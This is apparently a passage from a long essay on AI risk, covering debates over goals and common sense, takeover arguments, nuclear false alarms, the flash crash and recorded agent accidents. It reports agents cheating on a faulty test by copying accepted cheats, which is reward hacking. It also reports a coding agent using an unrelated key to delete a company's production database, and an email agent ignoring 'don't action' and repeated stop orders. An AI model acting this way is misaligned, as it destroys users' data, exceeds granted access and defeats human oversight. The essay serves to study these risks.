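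As for the Go player, Häggström says that a thought can be "accessible" to an agent in two senses: the agent can consider it, or the agent can conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go player could certainly consider whether it is better to keep a promise. But greater intelligence makes false conclusions, such as that the moon is made of green cheese, less accessible in the second sense. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then it is false that keeping a promise is better when the number of wins stays the same.

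Müller and Cannon could object that this isn't what "better" means. Häggström therefore offers two definitions that don't refer to the machine's goal, one based on the Ten Commandments and the other on the world's total pleasure minus suffering. The machine could work out that killing everyone would break the commandments and reduce that total, but he expects its reaction to be "Yes, but so what", because its goal is to win at Go.

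Müller and Cannon deny that an agent could take a wide enough view of the world to threaten humanity without also examining its own goals. Häggström instead denies that examining those goals would give the agent a reason to drop them. His argument doesn't require the agent to lack common sense. In his version, it knows that people don't want to die, takes this into account wherever it affects the plan, and goes ahead anyway. This is a case of disregarded knowledge, and the resulting deaths are deliberate harm even though the agent bears no one ill will.

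This answers the paradox as a logical objection, but it assumes an agent with a single, precise and permanent goal. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the machine couldn't outgrow its goal of making paper clips, Häggström replied that a machine that did so would never have had paper clips as its real final goal. Häggström admits that this reply is somewhat circular, since it assumes that such fixed goals are possible. People don't seem to have such goals, which he attributes to human confusion. He gives a heroin addict who robs his old mother as one of the closest human approximations to such a machine.

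But Müller and Cannon's appeal to human reflection is also weaker than it looks, because people who reconsider their goals sometimes settle on cruel ones. A con artist who reflects on his life may decide to target richer victims. Reflection has to start from something the agent already cares about, so how benign its conclusions are depends on what the agent cares about.

### What moral realism would change

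Häggström concedes that most of his argument would fail if three disputed ethical doctrines, which he together calls the Moral Realism Tall Order, were all true. The first is *moral realism*, which as he uses the term holds that objective moral truths exist regardless of anyone's goals. The second is a kind of *cognitivism* on which any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover those truths, and the third is a kind of *internalism* on which any such agent that knows them has to act on them. If all three hold, the paper clip maker will discover that it is doing wrong and stop.

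He is sceptical of the package but doesn't think anyone can rule it out, so it lowers his estimate of the probability of catastrophe, though not to zero. He estimated the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at around 10%.

The Tall Order also wouldn't guarantee that people survived. If the true morality is to maximise pleasure, a machine that obeyed it might convert all available matter, including human bodies, into whatever arrangement feels the most pleasure per kilogram, because human bodies are inefficient by that measure. Bostrom has suggested keeping the Milky Way for us and letting this happen to the rest of the accessible universe. Müller and Cannon themselves say there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't endorse that position.

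So moral realism isn't much help to someone whose confidence rests on common sense. An ordinary adult knows that a request for world happiness isn't a request to abolish people, but a machine that believed it had found a higher moral truth might override that knowledge. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) makes this point in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book on superintelligence, where he says he would feel safer with a superintelligence that followed the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that decided to consider the question for itself.

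### Understanding morality and following it

Davis disagrees with Bostrom mainly about how hard it would be to give an intelligent machine good values. As Davis reads him, Bostrom thinks that people will very likely build a highly intelligent machine eventually, but that giving it good values is very hard. Davis believes that understanding ethics as people now understand it is one of the easier problems in AI. A machine would need this understanding to follow a story. It would also need it to manipulate people, which Bostrom expects a superintelligence to do superbly, because anyone who seems completely amoral is at a great disadvantage in dealing with others. If the machine does understand human morality, Davis finds it hard to see what would prevent engineers from getting it to follow that morality.

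Davis proposes that the engineers choose a group of admirable people and tell the machine not to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The people have to be dead, so that the machine can't change their minds. He offers this only as a minimum standard that would forbid exterminating or enslaving anybody, not as a guide to daily life.

MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) replies that an AI could understand morality without becoming moral, much as you can understand a stranger's motives without adopting them. This makes it hard to decide when to give the machine the rule about admirable people. If engineers write the rule in early, before the machine understands much, they have to define "disapprove" themselves and may get it wrong. If they wait until the machine understands the word better than they do, it will already be powerful, and they will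 need some other reason to trust it.

MIRI also disputes that ethics would develop along with the rest of intelligence. Davis had pointed out that computer vision is hard too, and that Bostrom assumes people will solve it. But engineers can easily tell whether a program is getting better at visual puzzles, whereas people disagree about ethical questions. A mistake about ethics also needn't make the system less powerful. A robot's owners will notice if it can't see, because it keeps bumping into things, but they may not notice if it sees perfectly and doesn't care whom it hurts.

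Davis is right that a machine couldn't manipulate people well without knowing their moral standards, which supports the claim that a dangerous agent would have social common sense. But a manipulator uses that knowledge against those same people, so the example supports both sides.

Loosemore gives a different reason to expect an AI to act on what it understands. His "Maverick Nanny" is an AI told to make humans happy that decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. He imagines its programmers telling it that its reasoning can go wrong, that a design error has led it to a plan nobody wants, and that the drip is a perfect example. In this scenario, the disaster follows only if the machine answers that it doesn't care.

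Loosemore thinks that this answer makes no sense from a superintelligence. It would know that its abstract concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong and that it had to cut its searches short. To carry on regardless, it would have to assume that its conclusions could not be wrong, which he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He blames this assumption on a picture of AI in which a machine uses strict logic to derive plans from explicit statements of its goals. He expects better from a system in which a great many small elements adjust to one another at once, so that no single misstatement can control the result. He adds that nobody has built a generally intelligent machine of the logical kind, while the roughly seven billion people alive when he wrote were all examples of the other kind.

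Rob Bensinger of MIRI took the opposite view in his essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care". In its central passage, which Matthew Barnett quotes in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Bensinger argues that programmers don't fully understand human values when they write the first version of an AI, and that what they write keeps causing the machine's actions long after it understands those values perfectly. By then the machine knows what they meant, but nothing in it makes it act on that knowledge. A MIRI research agenda that Barnett also quotes compares this with contraception. People have learned that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable for the sake of reproduction, but this hasn't made them give up contraceptives.

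Loosemore treats a bad goal as a mistaken belief, which a reasonable machine would correct when it met the evidence, while Bensinger treats it as a desire, which no evidence can show to be false. For example, you can prove to someone that they are wrong about where a shop is, but not that they don't want to go there.

Which description fits depends on how people build the machine. If the goal is "do what we would approve of", and the machine uses everything it knows to work out what that means, the programmers' protest is evidence about the goal, and Loosemore is right that ignoring it would be stupid. If the goal is a fixed formula for measuring happiness, the protest is only evidence about what the programmers want. Loosemore's seven billion human examples also don't show that minds of his preferred kind are safe, because some people harm others whom they understand very well.

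### What language models changed

Most of this debate took place before machines could sensibly discuss what a request meant. Language models now can, and Barnett argued that this should make people at MIRI more optimistic. He agrees that they never expected a superintelligence to be ignorant of human values, but he says they expected trouble with two separate tasks: writing down a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, and getting an AI to care about those judgments. In his view, GPT-4 made substantial progress on the first. It usually gave a reasonable answer when asked whether an outcome was good, and it generally did what users intended instead of what they literally said.

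Barnett's evidence includes a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI about the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called the scene pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI, and explained that Mickey's instruction left out other things he cared about. Barnett wrote that he didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at any task of that kind.

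Yudkowsky replied that getting something into an AI's predictions is different from getting it into its preferences, and that only the second had ever seemed hard to him. Another critic compared consulting GPT-4 with phoning a random stranger to ask what is good, and argued that programmers could always have told a machine to do that, but it wouldn't have made the machine safe. Barnett's defenders thought this was a bad comparison because a stranger is slow and doesn't know the situation, while a language model inside an agent can follow the agent's whole train of thought.

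One of the defenders asked MIRI's side how anybody knows that a language model merely predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. Vojta Kovarik, a participant, was willing to say that current models do care about our preferences. But he worried that they might not keep caring in unfamiliar situations, under much stronger pressure to reach a goal, and with other aims competing for influence.

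Barnett seems to be right about the broom. In the older stories, a programmer often had to write down everything that mattered and forgot something. An agent built on a language model can fill in much of what the programmer left out, which makes this route to catastrophe less likely. That ability doesn't affect Häggström's argument, which doesn't depend on a misunderstanding.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) grants that power would help an agent reach most goals, but denies that agents would therefore seize it. He says money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Anyone who predicts a takeover has to show that AI agents will care so little about such things that they would accept permanently disempowering humanity to gain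 power.

Thorstad thinks that language models make this harder to show. In a well-known example, people tell a superintelligence to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives everyone tumours in order to run more trials. Thorstad told GPT-4o, which was already far from the best model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with this single aim, and it listed sensible research strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everybody with tumours, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

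This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that a clever machine must take orders literally. It is weaker evidence about what a powerful agent would do, because Thorstad asked for and got only a description of conduct. He also demands proof that a *wide range* of intelligent agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, but one such agent might be enough to cause a catastrophe if it were capable and nobody stopped it.

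*Architectural Wisdom* and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, both from 2026, disagree about the orthogonality thesis, which underlies this debate and holds that an intelligent agent could have almost any goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* rejects the thesis, arguing that knowledge and values evolved together in living things to serve survival and growth. What an organism learns depends on what it needs, so an intelligence with arbitrary goals is unrealistic. This may be true of organisms, but engineers don't have to make AI the same way. Even if they did, the AI would value its own survival and growth, which are the aims that worry people like Häggström.

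*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) defends the separation. It defines intelligence as the ability to pursue a given goal well and wisdom as the ability to judge whether the goal is worth pursuing, and it argues that more computing power won't turn the first into the second. Müller and Cannon drew nearly the same distinction but concluded that a machine with abilities broad enough to be dangerous would also be wise. *Architectural Wisdom* also warns, in a point relevant to Thorstad's experiment, that a system that learns from human deliberation may pick up patterns of reasoning that look wise, and that their difference from real wisdom may only appear when the system meets unfamiliar situations or people who are trying to mislead it.

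### Whether great skill and poor common sense still occur together

The paradox would matter much less if AI systems gained common sense as they became more skilled. Pinker wrote in 2019 that each AI system was an idiot savant, with a brittle mastery of its own problems and little ability to solve others. Today's models can handle a far wider range of problems, so it is reasonable to ask whether they have also gained common sense.

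In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Models have improved considerably since then.

Everyday competence still lags far behind mathematical ability. In 2026, the best agent on ShellBench left more than a third of its chores unfinished, the best model missed an unstated requirement in more than half of Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's phone tasks, and leading models got some of BrainBench's easy brainteasers wrong. These weren't necessarily the same models that did so well at the Olympiad, so the comparison is between the field's results in mathematics and its results on everyday tasks.

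People also make mistakes in housekeeping tasks. Someone in a hurry to free up space on a phone may delete a file that has no backup. Agents should therefore be compared with ordinary adults doing the same tasks under the same conditions, rather than held to a perfect score. It would be surprising if adults missed something important in more than half of the tasks. But an agent can also fail a task for reasons unrelated to common sense, such as an awkward website, so ShellBench's failure rate is an upper limit on how often a lack of common sense caused a failure.

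The commonsense gap has narrowed a great deal in conversation. A model like GPT-4o, which could explain what was wrong with giving everyone cancer, bears little resemblance to the literal-minded genie of older stories. Progress has been uneven, though, as with Choi's question about drying clothes. For agents carrying out tasks, ShellBench and the phone tasks both date from 2026, so they show that a gap exists but not how fast it is shrinking.

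A correct answer is also a poor guide to what an agent will do. Thorstad's second question mentioned infecting people, so the model only had to recognise that this was terrible. But an agent told to delete old documents has to consider, without being prompted, whether the user would mind losing an active project, and it has to do so at the right moment, among hundreds of irrelevant facts. Müller and Cannon's general has the same problem on the battlefield, where the hard part is noticing what has become relevant.

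An agent could correctly answer any number of questions about human values and still fail to use what it knows. Both sides of the older debate tended to overlook this possibility. Pinker assumed that a machine with enough understanding would apply it, and Häggström assumed that the machine would apply it in pursuit of its own goal.

None of this refutes the claim that an agent able to overpower resisting humans would need common sense. Proving theorems doesn't require guessing what a suspicious official is thinking, and a defender of the claim can say that taking over the world requires a different kind of ability. But the combination of great skill and poor judgement does show that the claim can't cover every dangerous system, and Müller and Cannon never said it did. After rejecting the standard argument, they wrote that the main issue people actually face is highly capable instrumental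 AI, which could do significant, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly.

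## The argument that capable agents without common sense cause accidents at scale

Some people agree with LeCun that AI systems have a poor grasp of the world, but find this alarming. In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, Bundy (2017) argued that the danger comes from machines that are too dumb, and that worrying about machines that are too smart distracts from it.

Bundy, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, argues that intelligence is not a single scale, like IQ, which AI is gradually climbing. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion but couldn't move the pieces on a physical board. People aren't used to this combination, because someone who plays Go at world level can nearly always cross a road and follow a conversation too. So when a machine wins at Go, people assume it must be fairly smart in other ways, and they rely on it for things it can't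 do. Bundy's examples are a medical system that recommends the wrong treatment for a disease it doesn't cover, and a self-driving car that crashed in a situation nobody had anticipated.

A reader, Myriam Abramson, objected that four narrow systems, such as Deep Blue, couldn't represent all of AI, and pointed to recent progress in vision and speech. Bundy replied that she was making the mistake he had described, by extrapolating from spectacular success in one area to success elsewhere. Abramson was more accurate about how broad AI would become, since a single agent can now apply for permits, hire staff and order supplies. But Bundy's point about trust still holds, because an agent that does 20 things well gives people more reason than a chess program did to expect common sense in the 21st.

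Bundy limited his argument by saying that dumb machines threaten individual people but not humanity, unless a machine has the autonomy to unleash weapons of mass destruction.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a related case in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023). In the near term, he worried less about superintelligence than about "Mediocre AI", which is unreliable but widely used and connected to other software. He thought that power matters more than intelligence, and that power often depends on access. In principle, he wrote, "a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world". Most of his examples involve criminals and terrorists using AI, which is misuse rather than accident. In June 2023, he said that he wasn't that concerned about human extinction "at least for now", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*.

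Both men argue that the danger depends on exposure. People might defeat a hostile agent's plan by resisting it, but resistance does little to prevent an accident because nobody knows it is coming.

### Volume and irreversible acts

Suppose that agents take 100 million consequential actions a day, such as sending payments and deleting files. That would be ten a day for each of 10 million people, roughly the number who set up Meta's agent Muse in its first six weeks. Suppose also that agents get one action in 100,000 wrong, and that one error in 1,000 does serious damage that nobody can undo. The number of serious accidents a day is then:

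100,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 1/1,000 = 1

Now suppose that developers halve the error rate while use grows tenfold:

1,000,000,000 × 1/200,000 × 1/1,000 = 5

Suppose agents cause one accident a day. If they then take ten times as many actions, and each action is half as likely to cause an accident, they will cause five accidents a day. Developers would have to cut the original error rate tenfold to keep the number at one.

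The figures are invented, and they don't account for what would have happened without the agents. If clerks doing the same work made one error in 10,000, handing it to agents would prevent accidents. That defence is weaker when use grows, because much of the added use would be for tasks nobody did before, such as renegotiating every household bill each month.

More serious accidents mean more chances of a catastrophe, though even five a day wouldn't add up to one if each affected a different family or firm. If one serious accident in a million were a catastrophe, one accident a day would produce a catastrophe about every 2,700 years on average, and five a day would produce one about every 550 years. Nobody knows whether one in a million is close to the true rate. The rate would be zero if agents could only reorder stock, and much higher if they ran power stations.

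Common sense also partly determines what share of errors can't be undone. Most adults slow down before an irreversible step, so they make fewer mistakes on those steps than on others. An agent that doesn't recognise such a step will take no more care over it than over any other. In the laptop example, deleting the family photographs takes the same command as deleting temporary files. Agents' errors may therefore not fall mainly on harmless actions. But a company can make many of these errors reversible by keeping deleted files for 30 days, even if the agent's common sense doesn't improve.

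### Overtrust

People who check agents' actions may still miss rare errors. If an agent made one error in 100,000 actions, somebody who checked 1,000 actions a day would find a mistake about once every 100 days. After two months without finding one, most people would start to skim. Skimming is a reasonable response to a good record, and it means a more reliable agent may get less supervision.

The overtrust Bundy describes makes this worse, because people decide what to check by thinking about what could plausibly go wrong. An employer might review a new manager's first contract, but would hardly think to ask whether someone able to negotiate it knew that the café had no stove. With an AI agent, asking about the stove may be the more useful check. Bundy wanted systems to recognise when a task was beyond their abilities and warn their users, which would direct people's attention to what needs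 checking.

### Shared failure

A thousand copies of one AI model all have the same gaps in their knowledge, unlike a thousand human clerks. Sharing gaps hardly changes the average number of errors, but it makes many more of them happen together.

If 1,000 copies of an agent each have a 0.001 probability of failing at a task, an average of one copy will fail each time they all attempt it. If the failures are independent, usually zero, one or two copies will fail. If the failures all come from the same gap in common sense, either every copy will fail or none will.

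| Result when all 1,000 copies attempt the task | Independent failures | Fully shared gap |
|---|---|---|
| No copy fails | 37% | 99.9% |
| Ten or more copies fail | about 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| All 1,000 copies fail | practically never | 1 in 1,000 |

If the copies fail independently, something goes wrong on most days, and people soon learn that the copies are fallible. If they share a gap and there is one attempt a day, there is a 48% chance that two years will pass without a failure. A long clean record is therefore much weaker evidence of safety when all the copies might fail at once.

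Every copy of an agent failing at once is an extreme case, because it requires a shared trigger as well as a shared gap in common sense. If every copy misunderstands synchronised folders, but users ask them to free up space in different weeks, the first few lost photo collections can serve as a warning. Copies fail together when something changes for all of them at once, for instance if a bank rewords a form overnight and every copy misreads the new wording.

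Agents that read one another's work can also fail together without a shared trigger. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test, which every correct solution failed. Their instructions were not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task. An agent could honestly fail the test or report it, or cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer that the test required.

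In the model that Vaid used most, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced copying but did not stop it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record showed no verdict on the cheat, compared with 82% if it showed the cheat as accepted.

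Every agent in Vaid's experiments had the rule in its instructions, and many wrote in their reasoning that the cheat was all right because it had been accepted earlier. This is closer to disregarding a rule than to not knowing it, and the cheats served the agents' goal of passing the test, so they weren't accidents. The experiments are still relevant to accidents because they show that agents' failures can stop being independent once agents see each other's work. Vaid suggests two explanations: agents treat the accepted label as permission, and the record gives them a method that works. If the second is even partly right, an honest mistake might spread in the same way, though he didn't test that.

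The results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat himself in most of the experiments. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem.

### False missile alarms

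Bundy's exception comes from the Strategic Defense Initiative, which President Ronald Reagan and the physicist Edward Teller proposed in 1983. Satellites would detect a Soviet missile launch, and X-ray lasers would destroy the missiles before they reached orbit. This had to happen within seconds, too fast for a person to approve it. Bundy and many other computer scientists argued that the most likely outcome was a false alarm that set off the nuclear war the system was supposed to prevent. He doesn't explain how firing lasers in response to a false alarm would start a war, though the Soviet Union might well have mistaken it for an attack. He recalls that British defence scientists working on the project admitted that they agreed with this analysis, and says the United States later quietly turned the programme into something saner.

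The computer scientists had precedents. In the 1950s, a radar system misidentified a flock of geese as Soviet bombers, according to the Council for a Livable World, an arms control group. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) recounts that in October 1960 a radar in Greenland detected the rising moon and reported a massive Soviet attack with a certainty of 99.9%.

The best-known case came just after midnight on 26 September 1983, when the Soviet Union's new warning satellites reported the launch of five American missiles. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that sunlight reflected off high clouds looked like rocket flames because the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields had lined up. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. His superiors had told him repeatedly that an American attack would be massive, and he reasoned that nobody starts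 a war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed no missiles.

Petrov was using common sense about purposes. The satellites could detect a bright light in the right place, but they had no information about why anybody would launch missiles. Petrov knew enough about those reasons to see that a report of five missiles was absurd.

This kind of rescue only works when the error looks absurd. Forden notes that if the glint had looked like hundreds of launches, the Soviet Union might have fired its own missiles by mistake. The American side had a more believable false alarm in November 1979, when somebody accidentally loaded a realistic training tape into the warning computer and screens at three command centres showed a massive Soviet strike. At least ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president aboard. Officers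 cancelled the alert within minutes because they could check the raw satellite and radar data, which showed no missiles.

Seven months later, a faulty computer chip made the displays show two missiles, then none, then 200. Many officers took this less seriously, but they again checked the raw data. In these cases, people had the common sense to doubt the machine, a separate source of information to check it against, and the few minutes they needed to do so. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that after the false alerts, the US defence secretary told President Jimmy Carter to be prepared for another one, but said that "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis. A laser system that had to fire within seconds would have left no time for such safeguards.

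These warning systems could detect and report but not act, which is why their errors did so little harm. An AI agent that did Petrov's job with no more understanding than the satellites would be much more dangerous than a good officer with faulty satellites, or a faulty warning system that can only send a message.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour. The Dow Jones lost about 1,000 points, most of it within minutes. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, US regulators traced the trigger to a mutual fund company that wanted to protect itself against a market fall. Its program sold 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, in about 20 minutes.

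WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes a program that sold contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High volume suggests plenty of buyers on a normal day, but in a panic it may just mean that everybody is trying to get out. A program that uses only volume can't tell these apart, so it sells faster when it should stop. Someone asking a human broker to sell the contracts wouldn't need to add "but not if the market is collapsing".

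In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the agency that regulates US futures markets, stressed that the crash had no single culprit. Chilton pointed out that bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day and that buyers were already scarce. When the large sale hit one market, traders who profit from price differences spread the disruption to other markets within minutes. Another explanation of the crash is deliberate market manipulation. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very rapidly, got much of the public blame, but *The Flash Crash*, a study of detailed trading records, found that they didn't cause it. They traded in much the same way as on the three previous days. So the market could crash even while each program behaved normally.

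The crash happened too fast for people to understand it as it unfolded. The exchange's software interrupted it by automatically pausing trading in the futures contract for five seconds, as CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, explained. Prices then stabilised, and investors who thought shares had become cheap started buying. The software didn't need to understand markets, because it followed a rule that somebody had written in advance for this kind of emergency. That counts against the idea that only common sense can protect people from systems that lack it. It also helped that prices can recover, whereas a pause can't undo a death or the destruction of a power station.

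### Whether accidents stay local and teach people

The main objection to the accident argument is that people learn from accidents. Pinker called the stories about literal-minded machines self-refuting, and he thinks the people who tell them ignore the safety culture of modern societies. Governments and engineers used accident statistics to write regulations and redesign machines, and death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the 20th century. In a Wall Street Journal essay, he reports that over the past century Americans became 99% less likely to die in a plane crash and 96% less likely to die in a car accident, but only 59% less likely to die from a fall.

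This is strong evidence against the pessimistic version of the volume calculation, in which the halved error rate was an arbitrary assumption. If developers cut the rate by 99% while use grew tenfold, there would be one serious accident every ten days instead of five a day. People often put up with a new technology's early accidents and then make it far safer than anyone expected.

But the improvement took decades, and conditions helped people learn. When a plane crashes, everyone knows about it. Investigators can usually establish why, airlines can ground the other planes until engineers fix the fault, and the same type of plane will still be flying years later. Above all, no single crash can destroy the aviation industry or the society that investigates it.

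Agents' accidents won't always be visible. A supplier who receives a baffling email from an agent may stop doing business with the agent's owner, who may never find out why. Lessons from past accidents may also go out of date, because developers replace their models every few months and a new model may have different gaps in common sense. Failures shared by many agents are even harder to learn from, since they may cause no trouble for years and then a great deal at once. Trial and error also can't prevent an accident that would kill very many people the first time it happened.

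The missile alarms show how feedback works and where it falls short. After the training tape incident, the US Defense Department built a separate training facility so the same mistake couldn't happen again. After the 1983 alarm, the Soviet Union apparently added satellites that viewed the missile fields from a second angle. These repairs were sensible, but Forden observes that each dealt with a specific problem. The chip failed in the same American warning system only seven months after the tape incident. In 1995, Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket looked like an American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin activated the device that lets Russia's president consult his military advisers during an attack.

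### Accidents in tightly coupled systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered an explanation of why this keeps happening in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book that grew out of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The book classifies systems by two properties. In a *complex* system, parts affect each other in ways that the designers didn't foresee and operators can't easily see. In a *tightly coupled* system, each step follows quickly from the one before, with little slack or opportunity to stop. A nuclear plant is both. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so confusion in one department seldom disrupts another.

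Perrow argued that, in systems of that kind, small failures will sooner or later combine faster than anyone can understand them. He called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are frequent. Extra safety devices may not help, since each one is another part that can interact with the others. The 1979 false alarm fits this well, because the tape that caused it was meant for training people to respond to attacks. Paul Bracken, a political scientist at Yale, similarly described the American and Soviet warning systems as so tightly coupled that a disturbance in one part could grow as it spread through the whole.

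Perrow's critics included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley, who studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Under his theory, these should have been prone to disaster, but they went for long periods with very few serious accidents. The researchers credited constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of letting whoever knew most about a problem take charge of it, regardless of rank. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected that Perrow gave no good way to measure complexity or coupling, and that most disasters have simpler causes, such as managers who ignore warnings. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the history of American nuclear weapons to compare Perrow's view with the Berkeley group's. He had expected the record to favour the Berkeley group, but found so many near misses that he sided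 mostly with Perrow.

The critics are right that "sooner or later" is a weak prediction, since it fits one disaster a decade as well as one in a thousand years. But Perrow's two properties still help in judging where an agent's lack of common sense would matter most. An agent that drafts emails for a person to send is loosely coupled to other systems. If it can also pay invoices and instruct other firms' agents, one misunderstanding may spread to those firms before anyone notices. A pause or a spending limit loosens the coupling, as the five-second trading pause did in 2010.

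The Berkeley research on aircraft carriers is less reassuring when applied to agents. The carrier crews were good at noticing when something looked odd and at improvising when the procedures didn't fit, and both skills depend heavily on common sense. They also had years of practice with equipment that changed slowly. An organisation that replaced most of such a crew with agents might keep the training manuals and the overlapping checks, but if copies of the same model did the checking, they could all miss the same problem.

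## What recorded agent accidents show about causes and size

The missile alarms and the flash crash involved far simpler programs than today's agents. Since 2025, people have published many accounts of accidents with agents built on language models. Most of the best-known ones involve deleted data. These losses are small, but the people affected have often published their instructions and some of the agent's commands, so outsiders can try to work out whether the agent lacked a fact, failed to use it or acted against it.

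### A guess about a shared disk

Jer Crane's small company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental firms use to manage their bookings and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the software where developers can test changes without affecting customers. Crane gave his account about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

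The agent came across login details that didn't match. Instead of reporting this and stopping, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a rented disk) at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It needed a digital key to do this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that key for managing web addresses and didn't know it could also delete disks. The agent sent a single command, and within nine seconds PocketOS had lost its live database and the backups on the same disk.

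When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and hadn't checked. It also listed rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. By this account, the agent was missing a fact about Railway's disks. Few adults would know that fact either, but most would find out what was on a disk before wiping it, and they wouldn't use a key they hadn't been given. The agent's instructions called for that kind of caution, but it didn't follow them.

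The agent may instead have considered the rule and deleted the disk anyway, which would make this a case of disregarded knowledge. Its confession can't show which explanation is right, because the agent wrote it afterward in reply to Crane's question, and a language model can produce a plausible reason for an action whether or not that reason played any part in it.

Accounts conflict over whether the lost data was fully recovered. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that a three-month gap remained even after Railway helped. But Crane said on Sunday that Railway had restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief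 executive hearing about the problem, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Crane had just attacked Railway in public and called his lawyers, so he had little reason to overstate its help. The three-month gap probably describes what was missing before Railway restored the data.

Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains why the data survived. The company keeps a second set of backups at another site in case a data centre fails. Its dashboard gives customers 48 hours to undo a deletion. The older route the agent used had no such delay, but Railway has since added one. Crane had complained that every key gave full access. Abdelwahab says narrower keys existed, but the website didn't make it obvious which to choose.

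### A lost instruction

Summer Yue works on AI safety at Meta. In February 2026, she asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a small computer at her home, to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agent began deleting emails anyway. Over about three minutes, she messaged it from her phone to ask what it was doing and then told it three times to stop. It continued until she ran to the computer and shut it down. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

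Yue blamed compaction. When a task grows too long for a model's context window, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary, and in this case the summary left out her instruction. Gizmodo reported that the agent instead told her it remembered the instruction and had violated it. Yue's explanation is more believable, because the agent would have learned the instruction from her complaint even if the summary had left it out. Compaction would also explain why the arrangement failed when she moved to a real inbox, which was large enough to trigger it, after weeks without trouble on a small test inbox (Goldman, 2026).

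If Yue is right, the agent was missing an instruction rather than knowledge of the world, but common sense could still have helped. In one of its notes, the agent called its plan a "nuclear option" that would trash everything older than a certain date except items on a keep list. A human assistant who had forgotten the boss's instruction about deleting would probably ask before throwing out most of the boss's mail.

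Compaction doesn't explain why the agent ignored the orders to stop, since those were new. The software may not have shown them to the model until the model had finished what it was doing. If the model did see them in time, it disregarded a plain command. Either way, Yue had no working way at hand to stop the agent. She called trusting it with her real inbox a "rookie mistake". Her weeks of testing had been good evidence only about how it handled small inboxes.

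### Commands that did something else

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had deleted 48,218 project files in 103 seconds. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that the developer had told it to change only a copy and not to touch the original. According to the French article *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, the agent wrote a cleanup script that failed to recognise junctions, which are entries on a Windows disk that look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere. The script apparently followed the junctions out of the copy and into the original. It also damaged the local version history, which the developer could otherwise have used to recover the files.

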